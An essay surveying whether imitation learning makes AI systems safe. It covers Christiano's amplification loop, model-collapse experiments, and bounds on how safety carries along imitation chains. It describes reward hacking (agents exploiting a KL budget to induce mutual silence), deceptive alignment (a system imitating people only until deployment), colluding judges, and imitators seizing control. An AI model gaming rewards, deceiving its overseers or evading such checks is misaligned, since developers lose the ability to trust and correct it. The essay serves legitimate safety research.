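Christiano doubted that plain imitation was the right goal for the copying step. In *Against mimicry*, he considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main attraction is that it should never do anything the user would not do. But a machine whose abilities differ from a person's may be unable to copy the person exactly, and the closest copy it can produce may be useless.

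His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because that matches the person's behaviour in 5% of trials, whereas stacking slowly in 95% of trials and failing in the rest would match it in only 0.25%.

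An imitation test can reward the same useless behaviour. Suppose a judge sees one trial and rejects only what the person never does. The judge would always accept the robot that always fails, for an advantage of zero, and would reject the slow but successful robot 95% of the time, for an advantage of 0.475. Total variation distance does not favour the successful robot either, because it is 0.95 for both.

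Christiano expected most realistic systems to be unable to mimic people exactly in any rich domain. Language models have since become much better at mimicking people, at least in short conversations. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players identified it correctly only 60% of the time. But fooling people for two minutes is much easier than copying everything a person can do.

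An alternative to imitation is to train the system to maximise a person's approval of its actions. This seems safe if the system is too weak to deceive the person, while imitation seems better suited to a system powerful enough to imitate a person well. Christiano worried about systems in between, which might be able to manipulate a person but not imitate one.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's solution was to have the person do the task in a way that is easier to imitate. In the three-player game he describes, Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI system, each try to behave like the other, while Eva, the judge, tries to tell them apart. Hugh always completes the task. In the block example, he would learn to stack slowly, and Arthur could then match him.

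Arthur needs no goal of his own in the task. Hugh always succeeds, so if Eva can tell success from failure, Arthur has to succeed too to look like Hugh. Only Hugh decides how to achieve the goal, and Christiano thought this made a carefully planned disaster much less likely.

The method can teach Arthur only what both players can do in a similar way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns nothing about moving, although both can move. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. In a video game, Eva might learn that only humans collect a certain kind of star, so Hugh would have to stop collecting them. For harder tasks, Eva might have to explain her verdicts, or Hugh might need AI assistance to imitate Arthur.

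Hugh no longer behaves normally because he avoids anything Arthur cannot copy, so passing shows only that Arthur can complete the task in a way that both of them can manage. To raise capability further, the developer still has to amplify the result.

### Yudkowsky's challenge about inexact copies

An error of 0.001 limits how often a copy goes wrong, but not how badly. Yudkowsky argues that the kind of error matters most. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as the original. A copy that was just like Christiano but slightly less clever would be nearly as safe. But if we knew only that people could not tell the copy from Christiano, we would have no protection against anything people cannot detect.

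For example, a developer might ask for a program that solves Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily check that the program works, but would find it much harder to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send hidden phone signals. Yudkowsky's point applies to A ≥ B, which depends on what one judge can notice.

Yudkowsky calls an imperfect copy a D-imitation, where D is the degree of imperfection. A copy of an amplified system built from D-imitations is a DD-imitation. He says the proposal would interest him in practice only if both kinds of copy reliably kept the good intentions of the people they imitate, and if many copies together were capable enough to do very difficult work safely. He doubts this, because people who each understand one small step of a process may be unable to tell whether the whole does good or harm.

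He also thinks that imitating someone accurately is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that plays Go exactly like the historical master Shusaku is harder to build than one that beats him. An AI system that could imitate people very accurately might therefore be powerful enough to be dangerous before the loop had done anything to make it safe.

Finding dishonest imitators could also require a lot of human data. Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors of human behaviour and using real human answers to eliminate the unfaithful ones. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million samples, each consisting of a day of a person's thought. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, but by then he had become pessimistic about this method for other reasons.

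Christiano accepted that these were real difficulties and agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He expected the copies to make many mistakes, but aimed to limit these to mistakes that made them less competent without making them malicious. A smarter overseer, produced by amplification, would examine how the copy reached its decisions and look for harmful side effects. Other methods would search for situations in which the copy might behave very badly. He said that if either the oversight or the search proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

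This reply is reasonable, but it loses the main appeal of imitation, which was that a good enough copy would be safe without further inspection. The safety of each round now depends on the overseer, and the error bound does not measure how good the overseer is.

### Whether a copy can keep learning

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a model trained to copy people doesn't learn the important human ability to build up an understanding of a new subject over years. A language model's knowledge is mostly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these stay fixed in ordinary use.

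Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to imitate a game-playing program while that program improves over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce everything the program learns by changing its own weights over millions of further steps. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice, because the only way to find out what such a program will learn is to run it. A model may therefore be able to imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a known subject, but not the process of learning.

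One commenter objected that a model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that notes are little use to a reader who lacks the concepts. He predicted that a model trained without any linear algebra would make no progress in the subject even if given several textbooks, but he said nobody had tried this. The commenter replied that training might teach a model to write explanations that it could absorb quickly.

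Byrnes had raised the same problem in 2025 against a proposal by Cole Wyeth, developed with Abram Demski. Their plan alternates augmentation and distillation:

1. A person, the principal, works with an AI advisor that is slightly smarter than the person.
2. The principal follows strict rules about which advice to accept, designed so that even a hostile advisor cannot do harm on average.
3. A new system learns to imitate the decisions the two make together.
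4. That system becomes the next principal and gets a smarter advisor.

Christiano's loop gets its extra capability from many calls to a weaker model, whereas Wyeth's gets it from a stronger model, the advisor, that the principal does not trust. Wyeth gives the example of a choice between a certain $6 and a gamble on one of ten numbers, some of which pay $10. If the advisor proves that seven numbers pay, the gamble is worth at least $7, and the principal should take it. If the advisor proves it for only five, the other five may all be losers, so the gamble may be worth only $5. But if even the advisor could not have worked out which of the other five pay, it could not have left those five unproven to mislead the principal. The principal can then assume that half of them pay and value the gamble at $7.50.

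The rules that would make this work for real advice do not exist yet. Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25% even if everyone did everything right. For the copying step, he relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction.

Byrnes replied that the first copying step would lose so much ability to learn that the plan could not recover. He proposed a test in which AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learns chess until it reaches grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500. A transformer is trained on every stage of AlphaZero's progress. Its weights are then frozen, and it has to keep improving until it reaches 3500. Wyeth agreed that this would fail, but thought a future imitation learner could succeed if it could also play about as many practice games as AlphaZero.

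In 2026 Wyeth agreed that fixed weights would not be enough, but argued that a system could still learn, purely by imitation, how to update its own weights the way a person learns. Byrnes then asked why anyone would need the rest of the plan, since a million fast copies of one good researcher could work on the problem directly. Wyeth answered that a copy might not stay faithful over the equivalent of a thousand years, and that people would eventually want systems more capable than humans, not just faster.

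Byrnes's argument is strong against a single frozen copy but weaker against the loop as a whole, because every round of distillation changes the weights. Byrnes accepts that a system of this kind might keep learning, although he would attribute the learning to the retraining and not the imitation. The loop can learn a new subject only if the amplified system can work out enough of it in each round to teach the next model, which raises Christiano's problem of the relativity textbook again.

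An ordinary imitation test would not detect the missing ability, because a game of ten rounds or fewer is too short to show whether an imitator could learn a subject over several months.

### Training repeatedly on model outputs

Researchers have run many experiments in which each model learns from the previous model's outputs. Most of these experiments include little or no amplification, so they show what repeated copying does on its own.

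Repeated copying tends to lose whatever is rare. If one answer in 10,000 uses a certain method and the next model learns from 5,000 answers, there is a 61% chance that it sees no examples of the method. Researchers call the decline caused by repeated copying "model collapse."

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four small code-writing models for five rounds on programs the models had written, using 5,000 programs in each round. They compared training on all the programs with training on those selected by two kinds of filter. Outside filters accepted programs that compiled, or programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. With the other kind, each model scored its own programs and kept the highest-scoring quarter. The table shows how often a single attempt solved a problem from HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises. For each kind of filter, it gives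 the result for the version that did best on these exercises.

| Model | Before | No filter | Outside filter | Model's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got worse with every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that a stable loop needs outside verification, but these results only weakly support that. The models' own filters did best for three of the four models, and on a second set of exercises two models did best with no filter. The outside filters were also weak, because none checked whether a program gave the right output. With the compile filter, 90% of Qwen's accepted programs ran, up from 33%, but the model still got worse.

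Song and colleagues' theoretical argument is more convincing. If a model is equally likely to accept anything it tends to write, its filter has no effect. In one case, the models' scores for their own programs rose while their accuracy fell. Song and colleagues also prove that a model's filter can work nearly as well as a human reviewer if the two closely match. If the filter's acceptance probabilities are always within 0.01 of the human's, and the human accepts at least 20% of programs, the two distributions of accepted programs differ by an L1 distance of at most 0.1.

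In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the models' own text for ten generations, in English, German and Turkish. The models' language first became more compositional (it built complex expressions more regularly from simpler parts), then less so. Filtering by task success sustained the early gain, but random filtering did not. A developer who stopped after the first few generations might therefore have mistaken the start of a decline for progress.

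The choice of filter matters. *No Model Required* (2026) mentions a case in which keeping only grammatically acceptable text made collapse worse. It also lists other remedies, such as selecting text with a separate model or adding new human text in every generation. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) analyzed mathematically what happens when a generator's past outputs are mixed into the examples it learns from. They found conditions under which cleaning the data, marking machine-written text and filtering outputs work, and others under which they fail.

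Collapse may also be milder in practice than in these experiments. According to later analyses cited in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), severe collapse depends on strong assumptions, and realistic training may weaken it. The experiments by Song, Guo and their colleagues used fairly small models, and neither gave the models a person's help or many calls per question, so they do not test Christiano's loop. They are evidence that copying and light filtering are not enough.

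Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest using the imitation test as a training loop, in which imitators and judges improve by competing with each other. A better judge would force the imitator to improve. But a judge and its copies could also succeed by agreeing on a password, without becoming any more capable. Such a loop would need an outside check on ability, such as problems with known answers, just as AlphaGo's training relied on the rules of Go.

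## Judging whether safe behaviour carries along a chain

An imitation test is evidence only that one system can behave like another when told to. Suppose a developer trusts system C, and a chain of imitation tests shows that A can pass as C. A may still behave quite differently when it isn't told to imitate C, so the developer can't conclude from the tests that A is as safe as C.

### Ability and disposition

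In Mitropolsky and colleagues' test, the imitator is always instructed to act as its target, so a pass gives no evidence of how it behaves without that instruction. A model that passes as a cautious assistant for ten rounds may still delete files carelessly when it is not imitating anything. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they propose the test as a way to compare capability.

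A higher rank can even mean more danger, because a system that ranks above C can do what C can, and perhaps more. If C can write working malware and the tests cover that skill, every system above C can write it too, but those systems won't necessarily share C's habit of refusing to.

A developer could permanently instruct A to act as C. This would help only if A kept imitating C in real work, which may be nothing like a judge's questions. A user could also give A a different instruction, as a recursive judge does, or A might recognise the test and imitate C only while being tested.

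Training is a better basis for safety than an instruction because a system trained to copy C acts like C by default. Training also avoids the problem with Proposition 1, since a trained copy behaves the same way whether it is the target in one link or the imitator in the next. The total variation distance between the two ends of the chain is then at most the sum of the distances across its links. This bound leaves open how much safety a small distance guarantees.

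### Rare disasters

Suppose C causes serious harm in one task in a million, and the total variation distance between A and C over a whole task is at most 0.03. The probability of any event can then differ by at most 0.03 between the two systems, which allows A to cause harm in up to 30,001 tasks in a million. To guarantee that A causes harm at most twice as often as C, the distance between A and C would have to be at most one in a million.

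Direct testing also requires about three million tasks, with no harm in any of them, to show with 95% confidence that A's rate of harm is below one in a million.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) explains that total variation distance treats a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% as almost the same as a rise from one in a billion to 1%. The second rise is usually more worrying, because people tolerate bad events that have a one-in-ten chance but keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1%.

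A bound on likelihood ratios does limit how much more likely a rare event can become. If B is at most r times as likely as C to produce any given transcript of a task, then B is also at most r times as likely as C to cause any given event, however rare. If A is at most s times as likely as B to produce any transcript, then A is at most r × s times as likely as C to produce it. With three links and a ratio of 1.1 on each, the combined bound is 1.331, so harm that C causes once in a million tasks happens at most about 1.33 times in a million with the system at the far end.

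The product of the ratios can still grow large. Ten links with a ratio of 2 give 1,024, which turns a probability of one in a million into about one in a thousand. Ratios also multiply over messages. With a ratio of 1.01 per message at each link, three links and 20 messages give 1.01⁶⁰, or about 1.8.

The main difficulty is getting such a bound. If a copy makes a mistake that C never makes, even once in a billion tasks, the ratio is infinite. An experimenter who can read both systems' probabilities can calculate the ratio for any one transcript, but there are too many transcripts to check, and the dangerous ones rarely turn up in a sample.

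### A measure that does not add up

AI developers often use a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, averaged over what P does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same, and infinite if P ever does something that Q never does.

The order of P and Q matters. Suppose C never takes action x, B takes it with probability 0.001, and A takes it with probability 0.01. The table compares the three measures.

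| Systems compared | Total variation distance | Largest likelihood ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with C | 0.001 | infinite | KL(C‖B) = 0.001 |
| A with B | 0.009 | 10 | KL(A‖B) = 0.014 |
| A with C | 0.010 | infinite | KL(A‖C) = infinite |

Both KL divergences between neighbours are tiny, but the one between A and C is infinite. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so small values along a chain don't guarantee a small value between its two ends.

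The table shows the directions that developers can usually control. A copy learns from examples of what C does, which keeps KL(C‖B) small. A theorem in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) bounds the divergence of an expert from its copy, and the main terms of the bound shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. But KL(C‖B) is an average over C's actions, and C never takes action x, so x adds nothing to it. The likelihood ratio of B to C is infinite at the first link.

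A small KL(A‖C) would give real protection, though less than a bound on the likelihood ratio would. If KL(A‖C) were at most 0.03 nats, an event with a probability of one in a million under C would have a probability of at most about 0.4% under A.

### Keeping an optimiser close to an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies this to how developers train language models. A developer first trains a base model to predict human text, then uses reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent that earns more reward. The reward is a rough substitute for what the developer wants, so the developer penalises KL(agent‖base model) to discourage the agent from straying too far from the base model. In the table, the people who wrote the text are C, the base model is B, and the agent is A.

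Their main theorem is about an idealised base model that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its starting weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about people, and any event that has never happened before. Another hypothesis makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible.
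2. The second hypothesis needs only a slightly longer program. If it needs Δ extra bits, its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. No data from before the event can separate the two hypotheses, so this ratio stays the same however much data the base model has seen.
4. When the event happens, the base model gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about 2^−Δ or more. An agent can then adopt that behaviour permanently for a total KL cost of at most about Δ bits.

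If Δ is 20 bits, the base model on its own would start behaving this way about one time in a million. The agent can do it every time while diverging from the base model by 20 bits, or about 14 nats. The trusted people might never do it.

More data helps, but extremely slowly. As data accumulates, the simplest events have already occurred, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated new one, which raises Δ. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

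A limit on total variation distance would work even worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, even if the base model copies the trusted people perfectly. Under a limit on KL divergence, the agent still cannot do anything the base model never does.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

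The agents learned that mutual silence was a reliable strategy, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They diverged from Mixtral mostly in the first few replies, because once the silence was established, Mixtral also predicted more of it. Agents allowed 20 nats of divergence also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewarded turns. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it preferred the teacher played by Mixtral itself to the 20-nat agent about 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent about 85% of the time.

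A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour routine even if the base model would show it in only one conversation in 22,000. With 20 nats, the behaviour could start as rare as one conversation in 485 million. A penalty that looks small for each token can therefore allow a complete change in behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total instead.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent strayed further from people than from Mixtral, but they did not count such conversations, so this is a guess. Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple. In the 2025 version of their paper, they still describe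 existing systems as too weak to show exactly the failure they predict.

### An imitator that asks for help

A likelihood-ratio bound on the link between B and C repairs the chain. If B is at most r times as likely as C to do anything, then

KL(A‖C) ≤ KL(A‖B) + log r

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed an imitator that achieves r = 1 for the actions it chooses itself. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If the models give an action probabilities of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.44, the imitator takes it with probability 0.11. Where the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

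If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent kept within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

In a small simulation, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations on average, and no client left.

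The general guarantees are much weaker than this suggests. The true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight and α is a setting that controls how many models the imitator keeps in the set. For this bound to keep the chance of losing the true model below one in a million, α must be less than a millionth of w, and a smaller α means more requests for help.

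Requests for help can also make an action more likely than it is when the demonstrator acts alone. Suppose the demonstrator chooses an action half the time, while the imitator chooses it with probability 0.5 and asks for help with probability 0.2. The demonstrator would choose the action in half of those requests, which raises its total probability to 0.6. Such increases can multiply over many steps.

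Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a bound on rare events that allows for this, but it is too loose to use. Even with one step, two possible actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the bound is below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻³⁴⁵. The theorem shows that some protection is possible in principle, but it doesn't usefully limit the risk of a disaster whose probability under the demonstrator is one in a million.

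Nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues think a group of models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because the group could miss an important hypothesis.

The method also limits what an AI system can achieve. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter said that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. A person might reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that no person would take. Cohen and colleagues accept the limit and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman but not catastrophic.

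### Whether a good imitator of humans would be safe

Cohen and Hutter argue that pure imitation of people is much safer than reinforcement learning. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and an AI system that took control and let humanity die out would be doing so terribly.

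The argument does not cover agents that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning, which Cohen and Hutter consider dangerous if they become capable enough and plan over long periods. The argument also requires more than a low average error, because an imitator that behaved normally in all but one task in a million would be excellent by most measures but could still cause a disaster in that one task.

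In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett objected that the only reason nobody has taken control of humanity may be that nobody has been able to, and that we don't know what a person would do with that much power. Vasco Grilo replied that most people lose interest in extra wealth and power beyond a certain point, and that many imitators would gain power gradually and keep one another in check. Barnett still thought that many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could. He agreed that imitators are probably safe because he expected them to lack such power, not because he trusted human motives.

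Barnett's objection is strong against the claim about control but weaker against the claim about extinction, because he was also fairly confident that most people would not want everyone to die. Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people do want human extinction, so it matters whom the imitator copies. If one person in 100,000 wanted it, a perfect imitator that copied a random person in each conversation would share that wish in one conversation in 100,000.

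### What might grow inside an imitator

The other objections concern how the imitator works internally. To predict people well, a system may need a part that chooses what to think about. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this part would pursue accurate predictions and might seize resources to achieve them. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation that produces the prediction. They say the simplest view of the world that fits its experience is that its actions have no effects outside that computation, so it has no reason to plan such effects.

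Yudkowsky also argued that a system that can simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that a planning routine only outputs a plan, which something else would have to carry out. The routine also only needs to plan as people do, and people often plan lazily.

David Krueger objects that perfect planning may be simpler to describe than human planning, so a learner that prefers simple explanations might choose it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the explanation has to fit all the data, and people never behave like perfect planners who take over the world to make sure they achieve their goals.

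Krueger had called a similar reply a very good argument in the forum thread *Just Imitate Humans?*. But he thought a neural network might discover planning before it learned the limits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. This would matter most if the half-trained system could already act on the world. Another commenter worried that further training might never remove the problem, because the system could also improve its predictions by getting smarter while keeping its alien goals.

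In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a more deliberate kind of failure, in which a system might have its own goal, realise that it is in training, and imitate people only until its developers deploy it. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, a part of the network that only helps with the next prediction does not need to represent a future after training. Second, the network must already contain another part that works out what a person would do. During training, the only role of the scheming part is to let that answer through, which is trivial, so training should gradually repurpose it for something more useful. They admit that the second reply depends on the design of the network and is not conclusive.

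Even a faithful imitator will face situations that no person has. A commenter in the same thread noted that it might have to make plans in which it copies itself or thinks much faster than a person, and nothing in its training data shows how people would behave then. Under the thread's proposal, the imitator hands control back to real people whenever it expects to learn a lot from their choice. This keeps people involved but slows the system most in the least familiar situations.

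The guarantees from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda depend on realizability, the assumption that the true model of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses the imitator considers. They admit that this is often unrealistic. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has argued that the same condition is a problem for imitating people in general, because an imitator must usually be able to represent a human brain to learn to copy one exactly.

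Kosoy thinks today's networks are too small to represent a brain, but expects larger ones to get closer. Even then, a description of a brain would be very long, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses would give it very little weight. A shorter hypothesis might describe an intelligent agent that works out how people behave from broader facts about the world, such as their evolutionary history. This agent could predict people well while having goals of its own, and the learner might prefer it to a description of the brain itself.

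One reply is that such an agent might take too long to run, so a network with limited computing power would be more likely to run something faster. Kosoy doubts this would be enough, because simulating a brain already takes so much computation that the agent's extra reasoning might add little.

A low starting weight, w, is also a serious problem for the imitator that asks for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's limit on the number of requests grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. If each extra bit in the demonstrator's description halves w, it makes the limit about 16 times as large. For a description as long as a human brain's, the limit would be far too large to be useful.
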